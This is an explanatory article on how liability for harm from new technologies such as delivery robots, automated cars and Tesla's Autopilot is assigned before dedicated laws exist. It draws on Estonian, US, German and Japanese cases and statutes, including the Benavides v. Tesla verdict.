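# Interim liability rules for new technologies before dedicated legislation, and their effect on AI law

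## What decides who is liable before a law is written for a new technology?

Interim liability rules determine who pays for the harm a new technology causes before a legislature has passed a dedicated statute, such as an automated-vehicles act or an AI liability act. People harmed in the gap between the first harms and the statute's coming into force want compensation, so judges, regulators, insurers and companies assign responsibility using older law, general powers, permits and contracts. Most countries are in that position with artificial intelligence in 2026. They were in it earlier with automated driving, algorithmic trading (computer programs that buy and sell securities) and medical devices, and much of the evidence on whether interim rules last and whether they shape later statutes comes from those cases.

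### One collision under six rules

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). Starship Technologies, which operates the robot, said bright advertising boards and traffic lights had disoriented its sensors (Wilkins, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, 2026).

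Estonia's Traffic Act has defined a "self-driving delivery robot" since July 2017, but compensation falls under the Law of Obligations Act of 2001, a general code that predates the robots. *Delictual Liability for Damage Caused by Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Liivak and Lahe, 2018) analyses how that code would apply to a crash with no human driver, and most of its reasoning carries over to the Tallinn crossing.

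Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The bus driver braked for an obstacle that should not have been there, which is hard to call careless. Starship is a closer case. Estonian law presumes the fault of whoever unlawfully caused the harm, so the company would have to prove that it took care. Liivak and Lahe think the owner of a driverless vehicle could usually do so where a bug in the control program caused the crash, unless the owner had skipped software updates or ignored known errors. But unlike an ordinary owner, Starship runs a fleet of these machines, and a claimant would want to know what it had learned about illuminated advertisements beside crossings. If everyone took reasonable care, the passengers bear the loss under negligence law.

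Under product liability law, the maker or seller of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes. In Estonia, which follows an EU directive of 1985, the injured person need not prove carelessness, and software counts as a product, so a program that misreads a red light could well be defective. A maker is not liable if it never placed the product on the market, and Starship might argue that it sells deliveries and keeps the robots. Nor is a maker liable if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Liivak and Lahe think it possible that courts will accept this second defence too readily because they don't want to hold back new technology. Injured Estonians rarely sue manufacturers, and by 2018 the country's Supreme Court had not decided any cases under the product liability rules, so there is little case law to go on.

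Strict liability applies regardless of how much care was taken. Estonia has a general strict liability rule for anyone who controls an especially dangerous thing, meaning one that may cause major or frequent damage even when a professional handles it carefully. Liivak and Lahe have little doubt that a driverless car meets this test. A small delivery robot is much less certain to meet it, although the injuries to nine passengers give some support for saying that it does.

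Keeper liability makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable, usually with compulsory insurance. Under Estonian case law, the keeper is whoever decides when and where the vehicle moves, bears its costs and enjoys its benefits. The bus's keeper is the municipal company Tallinn Transport (TLT), which would owe compensation even though its driver did nothing wrong. Force majeure would excuse TLT, but the Supreme Court has described it as something like an extraordinary natural event, which would not include a delivery robot. A passenger with a contract of carriage would usually have to claim under the contract instead, and Estonian law does not require fault there either.

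The motor insurance statute, which the state gazette Riigi Teataja publishes in English, bars uninsured vehicles from traffic, so an insurer normally covers the keeper's liability. The same is largely true of ordinary bus crashes. After a Lux Express coach hit a slow truck in July 2025, injuring 29 of the 52 people on board, The Baltic Times' *Bus crash victims demanding thousands of euros from Lux Express* (2025) reported that liability insurance would cover most of the claims.

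It is unsettled whether Starship itself is the keeper of a motor vehicle. The Traffic Act excludes delivery robots from its definition of a power-driven vehicle, but the corresponding term in the Law of Obligations Act is broader and even covers aircraft.

An employer is liable for harm its staff carelessly cause at work. If the bus driver had been looking at a phone, TLT would also have been liable to the passengers under this rule. The rule does not cover a machine acting alone, but many "driverless" machines still rely on a person. On 23 July 2026 a taxi run by the driverless-car start-up Bliq collided with another car in Tallinn while an operator about 15 kilometres away was driving it. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (2026) explains that Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, who is fully responsible for the vehicle, and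 Bliq attributed the crash to human error. If such an operator is an employee, the injured can claim against the company.

In the United States, a federal law can pre-empt state law, including the state injury claims that a victim would otherwise bring. If the robot had rolled out in front of a bus in Arizona, and Congress had pre-empted injury claims against the makers of autonomous machines, the passengers would have lost even a strong case against Starship. They would have had to claim against the bus company or on their own insurance. Commentators have recommended that the federal government consider pre-emption for driverless cars because they expect a very large number of lawsuits. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that they exaggerate that number and that pre-emption is unwarranted. Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future*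 lists uncertainty about pre-emption and the lack of comprehensive regulation among the causes of delay for the technology.

In Tallinn, the passengers can seek compensation in several ways, and the easiest is to claim from the bus company and its insurer. Estonian law lets people who are jointly liable for the same harm claim against one another, so the company could then seek money from Starship. The main uncertainty is whether that second claim would succeed, and so whether Starship, whose machine ran the red light, would end up paying.

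Existing offences are harder to apply to new technologies than civil claims for money. TLT suggested that leaving the scene might be an offence. Starship denied that the robot had fled, and according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the company's telemetry showed it waiting in a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Even if the robot had fled, an offence requires someone who can be accused of it. Daily Journal's *No box for robot* describes the same difficulty in California, where a police officer could leave a parking ticket on a driverless car's windshield but had nobody in the car to accuse of a moving violation. It took a statute to close this gap. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the state within 72 hours.

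Older liability rules fit standalone software less well than they fit robots. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concludes that existing law is reasonably suited to self-driving cars and robots, and proposes a special regime only for developers of the most advanced AI software. One reason software fits less well is that American courts have long excluded services from product liability and looked for a tangible object when deciding what counts as a product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks courts should drop the tangibility test and treat AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can do. Until courts settle this, a person harmed by a chatbot may have to argue that it is a product before arguing that it is defective.

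### Where interim rules come from

An interim rule is any rule that assigns responsibility before a dedicated law exists, and courts are only one source of such rules. Judges work by analogy, and the choice of comparison can decide the case. When the automobile arrived, American law mostly let injured people sue a manufacturer only if they had a contract with it, and car buyers' contracts were with dealers. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let an injured owner sue the manufacturer for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern conditions. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* notes that lawyers have compared driverless cars to elevators, autopilots and human beings, among other things, and argues for comparing them to horses, which also perceive and interpret the world around them.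 Liivak and Lahe also draw on horses, citing an Estonian ruling that a rider who is not the animal's keeper may still control a "greater source of danger". They suggest that the same could hold for a driver who is not the vehicle's keeper.

Regulators make interim rules when they apply general powers to something new. In 2026 the Estonian Transport Authority allowed Tesla's driver-assistance system onto public roads. According to SUD.UA's *Estonia Allowed the Use of Tesla Autopilot on Public Roads* (2026), this took no new legislation because the driver must stay behind the wheel and remains responsible. The approval thus came with a liability rule. Lawyers quoted in Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla’s self-driving system for its roads* expect harder questions about insurance and liability to follow.

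Test permits can also decide who is liable. When a car hit a self-driving bus in Tallinn in July 2020, the ministry responsible for transport was allowing trials until a planned "robot act" was passed, provided a safety operator rode along. Postimees' *Law not ready for autonomous vehicle accidents* reported that the operator would be listed as the driver on the insurance form. An insurer's head of vehicle insurance saw no difficulty and compared the case to an accident involving a parked car. The government later dropped its plan for a national AI law and worked on the EU's instead, so the permit conditions stayed in place without the planned act.

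Such conditions can also change quickly and be hard for outsiders to follow. In May 2026, Tech.eu's *Bliq.ai wins approval for fully driverless road operations in Estonia* (2026) reported that the company could run cars with nobody behind the wheel. In July, bne IntelliNews reported that every remotely operated taxi still had to carry a safety driver.

Executive orders share this weakness because a later president can rescind them. President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI dealt more with testing and reporting than with compensation, and his successor rescinded it in 2025.

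Companies write their own interim rules in contracts and promises. Bolt, the Estonian firm whose delivery robot Starship was operating at the Tallinn crossing, told a passenger after a ride-hailing accident that it only ran an app on which drivers and riders agreed on journeys. The Harju County Court disagreed and ordered Bolt to pay €1,152.50, a ruling Bolt planned to appeal when ERR News' *Daily* covered it. A contract term therefore governs until someone challenges it, and most people will not do that over a sum that size. Promises can also be modest. 404 Media's *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian, company offered promo codes to apologize* found from a police report that after a Starship robot knocked over an employee at Arizona State University, the company offered her its insurance information and promo codes for its delivery service.

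Legislatures sometimes pass laws with expiration dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 stops a business from blaming its generative AI as a defense in a consumer-protection case. The legislature originally set the act to expire after one year, then extended it to 2027.

### Five hypotheses about how injury law absorbs inventions

In *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (2012), the American legal scholar Kyle Graham identifies five recurring themes in how courts first dealt with automobiles, airplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. He generalises from only a handful of technologies, so it is safest to treat the themes as hypotheses and test them against automated driving, algorithmic trading and medical devices.

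He begins by claiming that the first cases may be untypical of later ones and yet leave surprisingly persistent rules. *Nason v. West*, a New York decision of 1900 that the legal research service Alexi excerpts from a later Californian judgment, is an example of an untypical early case. The plaintiffs sued because a carefully driven motor carriage had frightened their horse, and the court did not regard the machine as a nuisance. Motoring lawsuits soon stopped being about frightened horses. In 1905 a four-page article could summarise all the American law on automobile injuries; by 1936 the subject would have needed an encyclopedia.

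The claim that early rules persist is more doubtful. Sharkey's history of product liability provides a good test. In 1965 the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, adopted strict liability for defective products. Most cases then concerned manufacturing faults, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Many lawsuits over bad designs and missing warnings came later, and the rule fit them poorly. By 1998 the next *Restatement* had limited strict liability to manufacturing faults. The early cases were untypical and their rule spread too far, but lawyers cut it back after about three decades.

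Graham also holds that courts decide early cases using analogies based on similar form, and that these analogies hold up poorly over time. An elevator and a driverless car both carry passengers without a driver, but an elevator doesn't have to predict what a cyclist will do. Another theme is that judges find it hard to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from its expected benefits. One example is the fear, so far only a fear, that Estonian courts might stretch the defence of undetectable defects to avoid impeding technology.

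The last two themes concern claims that nobody brings. People who take up a technology early may have claims that are harder to identify and win than those of later, mainstream users. And because injured people and their lawyers do not know whether a right to sue exists or what it is worth, few claims may appear for a long time. A slow start to litigation would therefore be a poor measure of how much harm a technology does. A lawsuit apparently over the same Arizona robot accident loosely fits this pattern. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported the suit in July 2026 and placed the injury in fall 2023, nearly three years earlier. But the delay could have many causes, and the woman was a bystander, not an early user.

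In a rival account, the order of the cases matters much less. *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018) attributes the great changes in American injury law to how frequent, severe and hard to prove the injuries from each wave of technology were, and to how useful society found the technology. On this account, locomotives and factory machinery led courts to replace an older strict liability with negligence. If Gifford is right, a badly chosen first case should do little lasting damage, because the mass of later injuries will push the law to where it was going anyway, whereas Graham's account implies that it matters a good deal who sues first.

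### What becomes of an interim rule

A dedicated statute can retain, codify or displace an interim rule. Take the Estonian rule that a remote operator counts as the driver, and suppose that parliament passes an automated-driving act. The act could retain the rule by leaving it in force alongside the act, codify it by writing it into the act, or displace it with something else, such as liability for the company that runs the fleet. It could also treat parts of the rule differently, for example by codifying the insurance part and leaving the rest to the courts. A rule's survival doesn't show that it is a good rule, since it may last through lock-in, when changing it has become expensive or politically difficult.

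An interim rule's influence on a later statute counts as shown only where the statute's drafters recorded it in committee reports, explanatory notes, consultation papers or similar documents. A record that they meant to get rid of the interim rule also shows influence. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because two texts can resemble each other through a common source. Estonia's product liability rules, for example, look much like those of other EU countries because all of them carry out the same directive. The case for borrowing is better for Estonia's keeper liability, which resembles Germany's, because German law was the main model for Estonian civil law after the country regained independence in 1991, as Liivak and Lahe note.

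## Who was held responsible for early automated-driving crashes?

The United States had no general statute on automated driving when the first fatal crashes happened, and legal blame fell mostly on the person behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged drivers, companies settled privately with injured people and bereaved families, and regulators relied on permits, recalls and reporting orders. In August 2025, a jury for the first time held Tesla liable for a death involving its Autopilot system, and Tesla has appealed.

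These cases involve two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving on the roads its makers designed it for, although a test vehicle may carry a safety driver who must take over in an emergency. A driver-assistance system such as Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps a set speed, but the human driver must watch the road at all times.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. Uber was testing its automated driving system in the car, and the system had been in control for about 19 minutes. Herzberg was the first person to die in a crash with an autonomous test vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the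 car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), remains the most detailed account.

Uber needed no permit to test in Arizona, which regulated automated vehicles through orders from its governor. An August 2015 order allowed them on public roads with or without anyone inside, as long as someone could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies running empty cars to declare in writing that they met a few conditions, such as having insurance and being able to bring a failing car to a safe state. The state transportation department had no process for checking these declarations. A company with a person in the car only had to follow existing law, so Uber filed no declaration.

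Uber had also removed some safeguards. Its test cars originally carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which let it run more cars. Whenever Uber's system was driving, the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres ahead. Over the next three seconds the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle and as an unknown object, then classified her as a bicycle. Each change erased her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

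At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it placed her directly in the car's path with no room to steer around her, which met its definition of an emergency. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause for emergencies, during which the system would neither brake nor alert the driver. After the pause it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

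The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She started steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked afterwards. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* recounts.

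The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Better software would probably also have had time. Even with Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake, a car at that speed needs roughly 40 metres to stop. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and Herzberg would have survived.

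### The settlement, the letter and the plea

Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks, on confidential terms. Her husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe, alleging that a brick path on the median was meant for people to cross there (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The median had signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

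In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office, which had taken the case because local prosecutors had a possible conflict of interest, wrote that it had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The office recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez would or should have seen. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter did not exonerate Uber, and he doubted it revealed much about developers' liability in future crashes.

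Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

The NTSB published its findings between the letter and the plea. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and added that Uber had assessed risks poorly, done too little about automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works) and barely supervised its drivers. Uber had cameras pointed at them, for instance, but rarely reviewed the footage. The board attributed Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture. It listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg's decision to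 cross where she did, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

Only Vasquez ended up with a criminal record, partly because the NTSB and the prosecutors had different jobs. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future crashes. It does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of damages suits over the accidents they describe. A prosecutor needs an offence and a defendant who committed it. Vasquez's conduct fit existing offences easily because she was in the driver's seat and looked away from the road. Uber's contribution was spread over decisions about staffing, braking and false alarms, each of which had some rationale and none of which broke an Arizona testing rule. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers before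 testing. If that rule had existed at the time, Uber would have had to write such a plan or break the law by testing without one, and prosecutors would have had more to use against the company.

The settlement is the other reason no court examined Uber's decisions. A civil court could have done so under negligence or product liability, with a lower standard of proof than a criminal court uses, but the family settled some 20 months before the NTSB reported. That was probably sensible for the family, though it meant the first death of its kind produced no ruling on the duty a developer owes pedestrians.

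Uber faced consequences outside court. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company kept its automated cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. But when the NTSB reported in November 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

### What regulators used in place of a statute

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, while the states regulate drivers and road use. A self-driving car is subject to both federal and state rules. In February 2016, NHTSA's chief counsel replied to Google, which was developing cars with no steering wheel or pedals and had asked how federal standards that mention a "driver" would apply. NHTSA said it would treat the self-driving system as the driver in Google's design, since no occupant could drive the car. The reply concerned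 vehicle equipment and didn't settle who would compensate an injured pedestrian. Google also still needed new rules or exemptions for some standards, such as the one requiring a foot-operated brake.

NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance listed 12 safety topics and invited developers to publish an assessment of their own work on each. The agency would neither approve nor check these assessments. By late 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one, though 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB found that the assessments varied widely in detail and asked NHTSA to require and evaluate them.

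State permits had more force. California had required them since 2014. To test with a driver on board, a company had to train its drivers, test its system in controlled conditions first, report crashes, and report each year how often a person or the system had ended automated driving. Critics objected that reporting this last figure gave companies a reason to keep a system engaged when it would be safer to hand control to the driver. As of June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing.

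Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when Uber was driving in Pittsburgh before Herzberg's death. The state published interim guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told NTSB investigators that the crash and the way Uber had tested significantly influenced them. Above 25 mph, a company needed either a second operator in the front seat or a single operator with enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied because they valued its approval. Uber was one of those that got a permit.

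In June 2021 NHTSA went beyond guidance and ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It could also press for recalls, because federal law requires manufacturers to fix safety defects at their own expense. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's remedy was a software update, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was enough.

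Recalls repair cars and reporting orders produce data, but neither compensates people injured in crashes. Injury claims stayed under state law. Manufacturers had little basis for arguing that federal law pre-empted these claims, because NHTSA had set no standard for automated driving that a state claim could conflict with.

### Cruise and the crash with no safety driver

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

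The robotaxi had nobody at the wheel who could be charged as Vasquez was, so officials acted against the company. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The department said the vehicles were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision.

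Cruise later paid fines for leaving the dragging out of its first accounts to regulators. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports under the 2021 crash-reporting order. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was reportedly worth between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

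The outcome differed from Tempe largely because different rules were in force. California could suspend Cruise's permit because it had issued one, and NHTSA could fine Cruise over an incomplete report because it had ordered companies to report crashes. In 2018, Arizona had no permit to withdraw and NHTSA had no such order. But if Cruise had fully reported the dragging on the first day, it might have paid no fines, and the law on how a robotaxi should behave after hitting someone would have been no clearer.

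### Drivers on trial, then Tesla

Driver-assistance systems still require a human driver, and early prosecutions targeted that driver, as in Tempe. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles, hit another car and killed two people in it. Prosecutors charged the driver, but not Tesla, with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated system. The driver pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023, and the court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

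Tesla also won its first civil trials over Autopilot, both in California state courts. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to a woman who said that Autopilot had steered her car into a curb. That October a Riverside County jury cleared the company over a 2019 crash in which a Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver. The jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect. The plaintiff in the first case and the person killed in the second had both been driving, so the jurors had to decide whether the car was to blame for harm to its own driver.

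*Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided on 1 August 2025, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was badly hurt. Autopilot would not go above 45 mph on that road, according to a pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, and McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster.

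McGee settled with the plaintiffs before trial. Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some of the claims but ruled that a jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" (quoted in Condon and Krisher, 2025, *Tesla’s Autopilot trial will rule whether EV that killed a stargazing student*).

### How the jury reached $243 million

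The jury put the losses from Benavides Leon's death at $59 million and Angulo's losses at $70 million, for a total of $129 million in compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

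Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of fault. Tesla therefore owed 33% of the $59 million and $70 million awards, or $42.57 million, and McGee's share was the remaining $86.43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to $242.57 million, which most reports round to $243 million.

More than four-fifths of that is punitive damages, so much of the dispute is over them. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own $42.57 million, which gives a cap of $127.71 million. The plaintiffs count the whole $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. Michigan Public (2025) explained that the dispute also depends on the wording of a pretrial agreement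 between the parties, and put Tesla's version of the total at $172 million, which is the capped sum calculated from rounded figures.

| Result of the appeal | Compensatory ($m) | Punitive ($m) | Tesla pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200 | 242.57 |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
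| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
| No punitive damages, and losses cut to $69m as Tesla asks | 22.77 | 0 | 22.77 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving interest and legal costs aside, Tesla would do better than the $60 million offer it rejected only in the last three rows.

### The arguments on appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The main arguments for Tesla are in its motion to the trial judge and in briefs that outside groups filed on 9 July 2026.

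The plaintiffs said that the 2019 Model S was defective because it lacked a geofence to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied in its motion that no car on sale in 2019 had all three, and that no car could have prevented a crash at McGee's speed. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, also argues that the missing features had drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind.

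Tesla's argument is strong on braking but much weaker on the other two features. Cadillac's Super Cruise, which went on sale in 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. This shows that the technology existed, though one product doesn't establish an industry custom. Tesla's own manual told owners that Autopilot was primarily for highways, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted by DW, emphasized the company's choice not to enforce this.

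Causation is harder for the plaintiffs. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argues that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing it. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The plaintiffs answer that he took his eyes off the road because he trusted Autopilot to handle whatever was ahead, and that a geofence would have made it clear that he had to drive the car himself. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla can cite this as proof that nothing would have made McGee careful, while the plaintiffs can ask why the car kept letting him use Autopilot again.

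The Chamber says that nobody needs to be warned that distracted driving can kill. Judge Bloom thought that McGee might not have known how little he should rely on Autopilot, and that the relevant passages in the manual were closer to instructions than warnings. The CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*, which harshly criticizes her ruling, reports that McGee admitted the manual advises against using Autopilot on city streets. But Tesla itself says he had not read its warnings.

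Tesla also wants a new trial because the jury heard about other crashes, Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars, and the company's handling of data from McGee's car. It called the data evidence a sideshow and noted that the judge had found no bad faith before the trial. That argument looks weaker now that the judge has penalised the company, in October 2025, for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher later recovered it.

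The punitive damages are probably the part of the verdict most vulnerable on appeal. Florida requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeals court ruled out punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla says that the evidence there was materially the same and that federal courts applying Florida law must follow the ruling. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That argument is weaker, because the division of fault measures each party's contribution to the crash, and a company can be one-third responsible because of conduct that deserves punishment. To overcome *Banner*, the plaintiffs need to show that their jury had evidence of recklessness that the state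 court did not.

These points reflect a disagreement about incentives. Tesla and its supporters predict that manufacturers will drop safety features if adding one exposes them to claims for not adding others. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made a similar argument about excessive punitive damages. Electrek, which covers electric cars and is sharply critical of Tesla, thinks the verdict finally makes it costly to oversell driver assistance. Under the verdict, manufacturers can restrict features to the conditions they were designed for and describe them accurately, which is cheaper than withdrawing them.

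The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems died in committee in March.

Tesla has meanwhile been settling other cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), describes a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a February 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a highway at the scene of an earlier accident, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the family's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that Musk's public statements could be challenged in court. The report attributes the settlement to that ruling, which is plausible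 but unconfirmed because the terms are secret. In June Tesla also settled a suit over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system. With each settlement, there are fewer cases that could produce rulings on what manufacturers owe, beyond the one pending in the Eleventh Circuit.

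## What happened to those rules when legislatures wrote automated-driving laws?

Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have all passed laws on automated driving, and in all three an injured person can still claim first from a motor insurer. The new laws mostly changed the legal position of the person in the driving seat. The US Congress has been trying to pass a law on automated driving since 2017 but has not done so, and state injury law and federal regulators' orders therefore still apply there by default.

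| Country | Earlier rule | Dedicated law | What became of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper strictly liable and insured | 2017 and 2021 amendments | Retained, with higher caps |
| Germany | Driver must watch the road | 2017 amendment | Partly displaced |
| Japan | Operator liable under a 1955 act | 2019 and 2022 traffic amendments | Retained |
| UK | Test driver responsible (2015 code) | 2024 act | Displaced for authorised cars |
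| UK | Insurer pays first (2018 act) | 2024 act | Retained |
| US | State injury law | None; bills pending | Still in force |

### Germany and Japan

German law has made the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable since 1909. The keeper must carry insurance, and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. None of this depends on who or what was steering, so a pedestrian hit by an automated car could already claim from the keeper or the insurer when parliament took up automated driving in 2017. In the explanatory memorandum to that year's bill, the government treated keeper liability as covering a crash caused by a failing system, and parliament kept the rule.

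The 2017 amendment did change the driver's position. German law presumes that a driver involved in a crash was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. Under the amendment, drivers of highly automated cars may turn away from the traffic, but must be ready to take over when the system prompts them to or when the need is obvious. Whoever switches the system on still counts as the driver. Someone who used the system as intended can now disprove fault more easily. Victims may therefore recover less, because fault-based claims have no upper limit and keeper liability does. Parliament doubled the limits for crashes in automated mode, to €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage. It also required these cars to record whether the human or the system was driving, which helps insurers recover payouts from manufacturers.

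The 2021 amendment allowed cars with no driver in approved operating areas. A "technical supervisor", who can remotely switch off the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre, takes over some of the driver's role. The keeper remains strictly liable, and the compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too. In 2017, a government-appointed ethics commission had predicted that responsibility would move from motorists to manufacturers and operators. Many safety duties did move to them, but the victim's first claim is still against the keeper.

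Japan reached a similar result with an older statute and an explicit time limit. Its Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 makes the "operator", usually the owner, liable for death and injury. To avoid liability, the operator must prove that both operator and driver took care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. Operators almost never manage this, so the rule works much like strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance.

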